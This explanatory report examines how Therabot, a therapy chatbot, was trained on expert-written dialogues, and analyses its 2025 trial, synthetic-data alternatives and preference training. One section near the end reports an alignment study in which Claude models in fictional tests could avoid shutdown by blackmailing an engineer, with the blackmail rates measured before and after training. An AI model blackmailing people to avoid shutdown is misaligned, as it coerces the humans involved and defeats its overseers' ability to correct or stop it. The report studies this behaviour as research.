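On What's Your Problem?, Jacobson said his team went through such manuals chapter by chapter, using only treatments that had been tested in randomised trials. The writers took from each chapter the techniques that would work in a text chat. These included most of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that aims to change habits of thought and behaviour. The writers invented a client with a problem and a personality, then wrote both the client's messages and the ideal reply to each. Another team member reviewed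 every dialogue before it went into the training data.

For the session on behavioural activation, for example, the client might write, "I cancelled on my friends again and lay in bed all weekend," and the reply might be, "Which of those plans would have been the easiest to keep?" (Both lines are invented for this report.) The client's line could have come from a forum, but the reply comes from someone who is trying to help and is not depressed.

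"Expert-written" is a generous description of these dialogues. Jacobson said that postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates wrote them, and the trial's registration, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, credits "research assistants". Much of the expertise therefore came from the manuals and the reviewers.

Jacobson says about 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on Therabot, and writing took only part of that time. The size of the dataset is less clear. When the podcast's host asked whether the team had written the equivalent of thousands of hours of sessions, Jacobson answered, "Hundreds of thousands." He can't have meant hours of ordinary therapy. An hour of talk runs to about 9,000 words, which a fast typist would need two hours to copy out, so typing that many sessions would have taken more hours than the whole project. He may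 have meant dialogues or single exchanges.

The writers also taught Therabot to stay in a therapist's role. Jacobson told Hepburn that it learned not to bring itself into the conversation or return a user's affection. If a user writes "I love you", it should ask what makes them feel that way. Such examples train a model not to act as a devoted companion, as well as not to act as a fellow sufferer.

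The team then tried to provoke bad replies and wrote new training data for each kind of failure. In one test, it asked for help losing weight. Most general-purpose models give that help, which is dangerous if the user is underweight and has an eating disorder. Other tests raised the ethics of suicide. Jacobson said the team continued until it stopped finding such failures.

The model trained on therapy videos gave about one acceptable reply in ten. With the new data, the figure rose to about nine in ten by mid-2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

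That is a large improvement, but Jacobson's team both wrote the ideal replies and judged how well the model matched them. Jacobson hasn't given a score for human therapists on the same scale or said whether the two models started from the same base model. The 90% figure is for a 2022 model that he described as tiny by today's standards, while the chatbot that patients later used in the trial used the newer models Falcon and Llama 2.

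### Which causes this removes

The new data clearly removes one of the four possible reasons for a model to answer in the client's voice, which is that some repliers were suffering themselves. In the earlier invented forum, 60% of replies opened with the replier's own distress, and a model trained on them with correct labels would do the same. If the team's writers never open a helper's reply that way, that share falls to zero.

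Dialogue still needs speaker labels even when the helper's replies are good. In the invented therapy transcript without labels, the therapist never complained, but the model still had a 32% chance of producing a distressed reply because the client often carried on speaking. Having experts write the helper's turns would give the same result if the client carried on just as often.

Written dialogue can prevent much of that carrying on. People in a recorded session pause, restart and talk over each other, but a writer can make the speakers take turns and end each client message where a reply should come. Suppose the client continues after a question like "What should I do?" only 5% of the time instead of 40%. If 80% of the client's lines still express distress, the chance of a distressed reply falls to 4%, even without labels. So some of Therabot's improvement could have come from tidier conversations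 rather than better therapy.

Speakers are easier to label correctly in expert-written dialogue than in a transcribed recording, because the writers know whose line they are writing. The writers can also keep the client's messages short so that they don't outweigh the helper's in the training loss, or the developer can exclude the client's messages from the loss by masking them.

Echoing is harder to remove because the client's "I" and "depressed" are still in the context when the model writes its reply. Thousands of examples in which a miserable message gets a calm answer should reduce this copying, but nobody has measured this for Therabot.

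Dialogue written by experts also avoids the "mm-hmm" that the second model copied from therapists, a problem outside the four causes. The team was writing for a chat window, so it had no reason to include sounds that only work with a nod.

### The 2025 trial

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot on 210 adults in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (NEJM AI, March 2025). They randomly assigned 106 people to get access immediately and the other 104 to a waiting list.

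Popular accounts often give the wrong number of participants. Dartmouth's announcement describes a trial of 106 people and only later mentions a control group of 104. The host of Depresh Mode called it a study of 106 people, leaving out the waiting-list control group.

As *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, the participants Dartmouth's announcement describes as diagnosed with an eating disorder were only at high risk of one. At the start, 142 of the 210 participants had depression, 116 had generalised anxiety and 89 were in the high-risk range for eating disorders, and many had more than one of these problems. The trial excluded people with active psychosis or bipolar disorder, and those in treatment for active suicidality.

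For four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group every day to start a conversation. For another four weeks they could go on using it without prompts. Everyone filled in questionnaires about their symptoms at the start, after four weeks and after eight. The average changes were:

| Symptoms | Week | Therabot | Waiting list | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4 | −6.13 | −2.63 | 0.85 |
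| Depression | 8 | −7.93 | −4.22 | 0.90 |
| Anxiety | 4 | −2.32 | −0.13 | 0.84 |
| Anxiety | 8 | −3.18 | −1.11 | 0.79 |
| Weight concerns | 4 | −9.83 | −1.66 | 0.82 |
| Weight concerns | 8 | −10.23 | −3.70 | 0.63 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups divided by how much people vary, and by a common rule of thumb 0.8 is large. These estimates are imprecise. For weight concerns at eight weeks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 (almost no benefit) to 1.18 (a very large benefit).

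The effect sizes also depend on how they are calculated. Individual changes in depression had a standard deviation of about 6 points. Dividing the difference between the groups at four weeks (3.5 points) by that gives 0.58, a medium effect. Heinz and his co-authors used a more elaborate statistical model, which probably explains their higher figure.

The best-known result is that depression fell by 51% on average among Therabot users. But people on the waiting list also improved, by just over half as much. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* notes that a drop of 5 points on the depression questionnaire counts as clinically meaningful. The average Therabot user improved by more than that, but the difference between the groups was only 3.5 points after four weeks and 3.7 after eight.

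The trial's design could have made Therabot look better than it is. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and they rated their own symptoms. They answered online advertisements, so they were probably more open to such a tool than most patients. About 27% were already receiving other treatment, though random assignment should have spread them fairly evenly between the groups. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people who expect help soon may put off looking for it elsewhere.

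Users grew fond of Therabot even though it doesn't return affection. The 95% of the group who tried it sent an average of 260 messages each and spent about six hours on it. They rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. Jacobson was surprised that some people wrote just to check in, as they might with a friend. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study, told Valley News that some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended.

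### What the trial shows about role swaps

The trial did not count role swaps, but its staff read the conversations closely enough to put a rough upper limit on how many occurred. For the first half of the trial, Jacobson checked nearly every message, usually within an hour, and colleagues read them too. Staff stepped in 15 times for safety reasons, such as a user's suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written.

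About 101 people sent 260 messages each, or some 26,000 in total. If Therabot answered each one, staff corrected about 0.05% of its replies. Even if every correction was for a role swap, that is far below the 2.8% failure rate in the earlier invented example, which would have produced more than 700 failures. Staff may have let mild slips pass, but they would hardly have ignored a chatbot that told a depressed patient it wanted its own life to be over.

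The corrections that we know about dealt with a different problem, in which Therabot still spoke as a helper but acted as a doctor instead of a therapist. Some users described the symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease in detail and asked how to treat it. Therabot gave them medical advice, when the team wanted it to send them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but staff contacted the users anyway. The model's medical knowledge presumably came from the general text that Falcon and Llama 2 had learned from, and the team's dialogues had not taught it to refer such questions to a doctor.

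So the trial version very rarely, if ever, spoke as a client. We can't tell from the trial whether the dialogues were the reason, because every participant who had a chatbot had the same one. No group used a Therabot trained on forum threads, or Llama 2 with only an instruction to act as a therapist. If the team started from a version of Llama 2 that its maker had already trained as an assistant, that training alone would have made a reply like the forum model's unlikely. The app also sent the model a prompt along with the conversation so far, which may have helped keep it in the therapist's role.

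Jacobson's experience does suggest that the data shape the chatbot's behaviour. He told Hepburn that the team has kept the same data while replacing the underlying models, and that Therabot's behaviour has stayed much more similar as a result. The newer models are mainly more intelligent. This is only an impression, but an informed one, since he has watched several models learn from the same dialogues.

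Jacobson has proposed that the next trial compare Therabot with human therapists. That would show how good the treatment is but would not settle this question. A comparison with a general chatbot would come closer. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a different therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. But even in that trial, the two chatbots differ in their prompts and design as well as in what they learned from.

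A researcher could answer this question cheaply, and without any patients, by training copies of one base model on equal amounts of forum threads, session transcripts and dialogues written by experts, all with the same labels. Raters would then count how often each copy spoke as the client.

### Cheaper substitutes

Few developers can spend 100,000 hours on a chatbot. The easiest alternative is to put the therapist's guidelines into the model's context without changing its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a set of documents for passages related to the client's message and adds them to the prompt.

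In *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi and Bucur (2026) compared models given CBT guidelines with models replying unaided, using transcripts of role-played sessions between licensed therapists and clients. The models could produce dialogue that looked like CBT, but they were limited in conveying empathy and staying consistent. Like a guideline, a training dialogue shows what a therapist should do, but it also gives the words for doing it.

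A large model can also write the dialogues. In *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Tahir (2024) used a version of Llama 3.1 405B to write CBT transcripts, then fine-tuned three much smaller models on them (Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all old by now). The smaller models then held sessions with a patient played by DeepSeek-V2.5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the sessions on a modified version of a scale that supervisors use to rate CBT therapists.

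The fine-tuned models scored 11.33 points higher on average than the ordinary assistant versions of the same models. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 67.86 with a standard deviation of about 7, so the gain was large compared with the variation between sessions. The fine-tuned models were weaker at sticking to the session's agenda and keeping track of long conversations.

Language models wrote the training transcripts, played the patients in those sessions and graded the results. Models playing clients tend to open up early and agree with whatever the counsellor proposes, so a therapist model can score well without facing a resistant patient. The judge may also prefer the polished replies that large models write. The result shows that a small model can learn to produce recognisable CBT from synthetic transcripts, but not whether it would help a depressed person. Therabot's trial did address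 that question for Therabot.

Unlike Therabot's early models, the assistant versions had already been trained by their makers to reply as helpers. So the 11 points measure better technique, and are weak evidence about whether synthetic transcripts would stop a base model from answering as the patient.

### Imitation or preference

A developer with good dialogues still has to choose how to train on them. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the good replies, while preference training also shows it worse ones. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), a follow-up by the same author, compared the two methods by training Llama 3.2 3B to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy. This therapy is related to CBT and teaches clients to accept painful thoughts and act on their values anyway. As in the earlier study, another model wrote the transcripts.

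The preference method was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation and comparison in a single loss. If $p^+$ is the average probability per token that the model gives to the better reply, and $p^-$ the same for the worse one, the loss is

$$L=-\log p^{+}-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p^{+}/(1-p^{+})}{p^{-}/(1-p^{-})}\right)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for failing to predict the good reply. The second depends on the odds of the good reply compared with the odds of the bad one, and *λ* sets how much it counts. (*σ* is the same function as in DPO, the method that calmed Gemma.)

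Suppose that $p^+$ is 0.5 and $p^-$ is 0.4. The odds are 1 and 0.67, so their ratio is 1.5 and the comparison adds a penalty of 0.51 before weighting. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.5, the imitation term improves, but the ratio and the comparison penalty stay the same. If training raises the good reply's probability to 0.6 and leaves the bad reply's at 0.4, the ratio grows to 2.25 and the penalty falls to 0.37.

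In simulated sessions, the ORPO models scored significantly higher than both the imitation-trained models and the original assistant on faithfulness to the therapy and on empathy. The judge was a language model, this time fine-tuned on human ratings. Writing out reasoning before each reply raised the imitation-trained model's faithfulness score by 2.68 points but made no clear difference to the ORPO model.

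The author's explanation is that preference training teaches the process of therapy, while imitation teaches its content. That is plausible but hard to confirm from scores alone. Preference training also has a simpler, practical advantage, which is that it can make role swaps less likely directly. A developer can include a reply such as "I feel that way too, I can't get out of bed" as the worse one in a preference pair. A set of good dialogues never contains a helper who says this, so imitation can only make the reply less likely by making others more likely. The study did not test this advantage, but preference training for an assistant's voice has reduced a similar fault, in which models answered as a character from the user's story.

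### Learning from giving advice

Expert dialogues would be more useful if a model learned a way of behaving from them as well as a set of replies. The best evidence that it can comes from outside therapy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In some of these tests, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

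The direct approach was to train on dilemmas similar to those in the test. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses alone cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and that the rate fell to 3% when the responses also included the model's ethical deliberation.

The researchers then tried a "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant advises them. According to Clauday, training on three million tokens of this worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a separate, automated assessment of its conduct, where training on test-like dilemmas had not helped.

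In the training data the assistant helped with someone else's problem, but in the test it faced a problem of its own. A model that had learned only to copy phrases should therefore have improved little on the test. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice taught the model ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. This fits the result for the imitation-trained therapy model, which also did better when it wrote out its reasons.

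A developer of a therapy chatbot could try the same thing by having the writers note why each reply suits the client. For example, a writer might explain that the client has just mentioned a dead brother, so advice about sleep can wait. With such notes, the second Therabot model might have learned what has to come before a remark about someone's mother. Nobody has tested them on a therapy chatbot, and good judgement in ethical dilemmas may not carry over to treating depression.

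Training a model on cases that resemble a test can also fix its behaviour in that test without fixing it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic versions of the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

Therabot's medical advice may be a small example of this. The team had trained and tested it heavily on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and reported no serious problems on those subjects. It went wrong on a subject the team had not expected patients to raise.

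### Cost, coverage and habits

At an assumed $25 an hour, 100,000 hours of work would cost $2.5 million. A large model can write a transcript for a tiny fraction of what a person's time costs, but the human dialogues can still be worth paying for because their cost is spread over every model trained on them. Language models go out of date within a year or two, but the team could use the same dialogues to train a tiny model, then Falcon and Llama 2, and then their successors.

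Developers can also have a model draft dialogues, with clinicians correcting them and writing the difficult cases themselves. Or a model could rewrite existing forum replies, as in the experiment where GPT-4.1 merged Reddit comments into single supportive answers. Both methods need a reviewer to check for replies in the wrong voice, since the drafting model can make the same mistakes as the model being trained.

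Experts can invent a patient with several disorders, but there are far too many combinations to cover them all, whatever the budget. Treatment manuals usually deal with one disorder at a time, and patients often have more than one. Jacobson gives the example of someone who drinks at parties to cope with social anxiety, for whom separate lessons on alcohol and anxiety would miss how the two are connected. His team added complex cases like this to the training data. Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in the project, told Valley News that he may see panic disorder, social anxiety, recurrent depression and an avoidant personality in one patient.

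The invented clients may also be too easy to help. A writer who has just read the chapter on exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear, will tend to create a client who needs exposure and describes the fear clearly. Real users wander off the subject or ask about something unrelated, such as a rash. The trial's 26,000 messages would be excellent examples of how real users write, but Heinz said that his team has never trained on participants' conversations. Doing so would require everyone's consent, and removing names would not be enough to keep people anonymous.

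A model can also pick up habits from writers, as it did from the therapists in the videos. Jacobson suggests answering "I love you" by saying how interesting it is to hear that, then asking the user to say more. This reply is sensible, but if 100 writers working from the same manuals all use that pattern, the chatbot will probably overuse it, as the earlier chatbot overused "mm-hmm". Reviewers who read one dialogue at a time are unlikely to notice, because each reply looks fine by itself. A developer can find the pattern by counting the openings of the helper's turns across the dataset, then ask the writers to vary the most common ones before training.
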